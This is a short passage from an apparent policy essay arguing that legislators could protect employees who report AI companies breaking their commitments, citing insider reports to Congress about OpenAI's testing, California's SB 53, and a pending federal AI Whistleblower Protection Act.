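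Finally, legislators could protect employees who report that a company is breaking its commitments. This is probably the least burdensome of the four options, and in 2024 Congress learned more about OpenAI's testing from insiders than from the company's letters. SB 53 protects some of these employees in California. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support from both parties but has not left committee.
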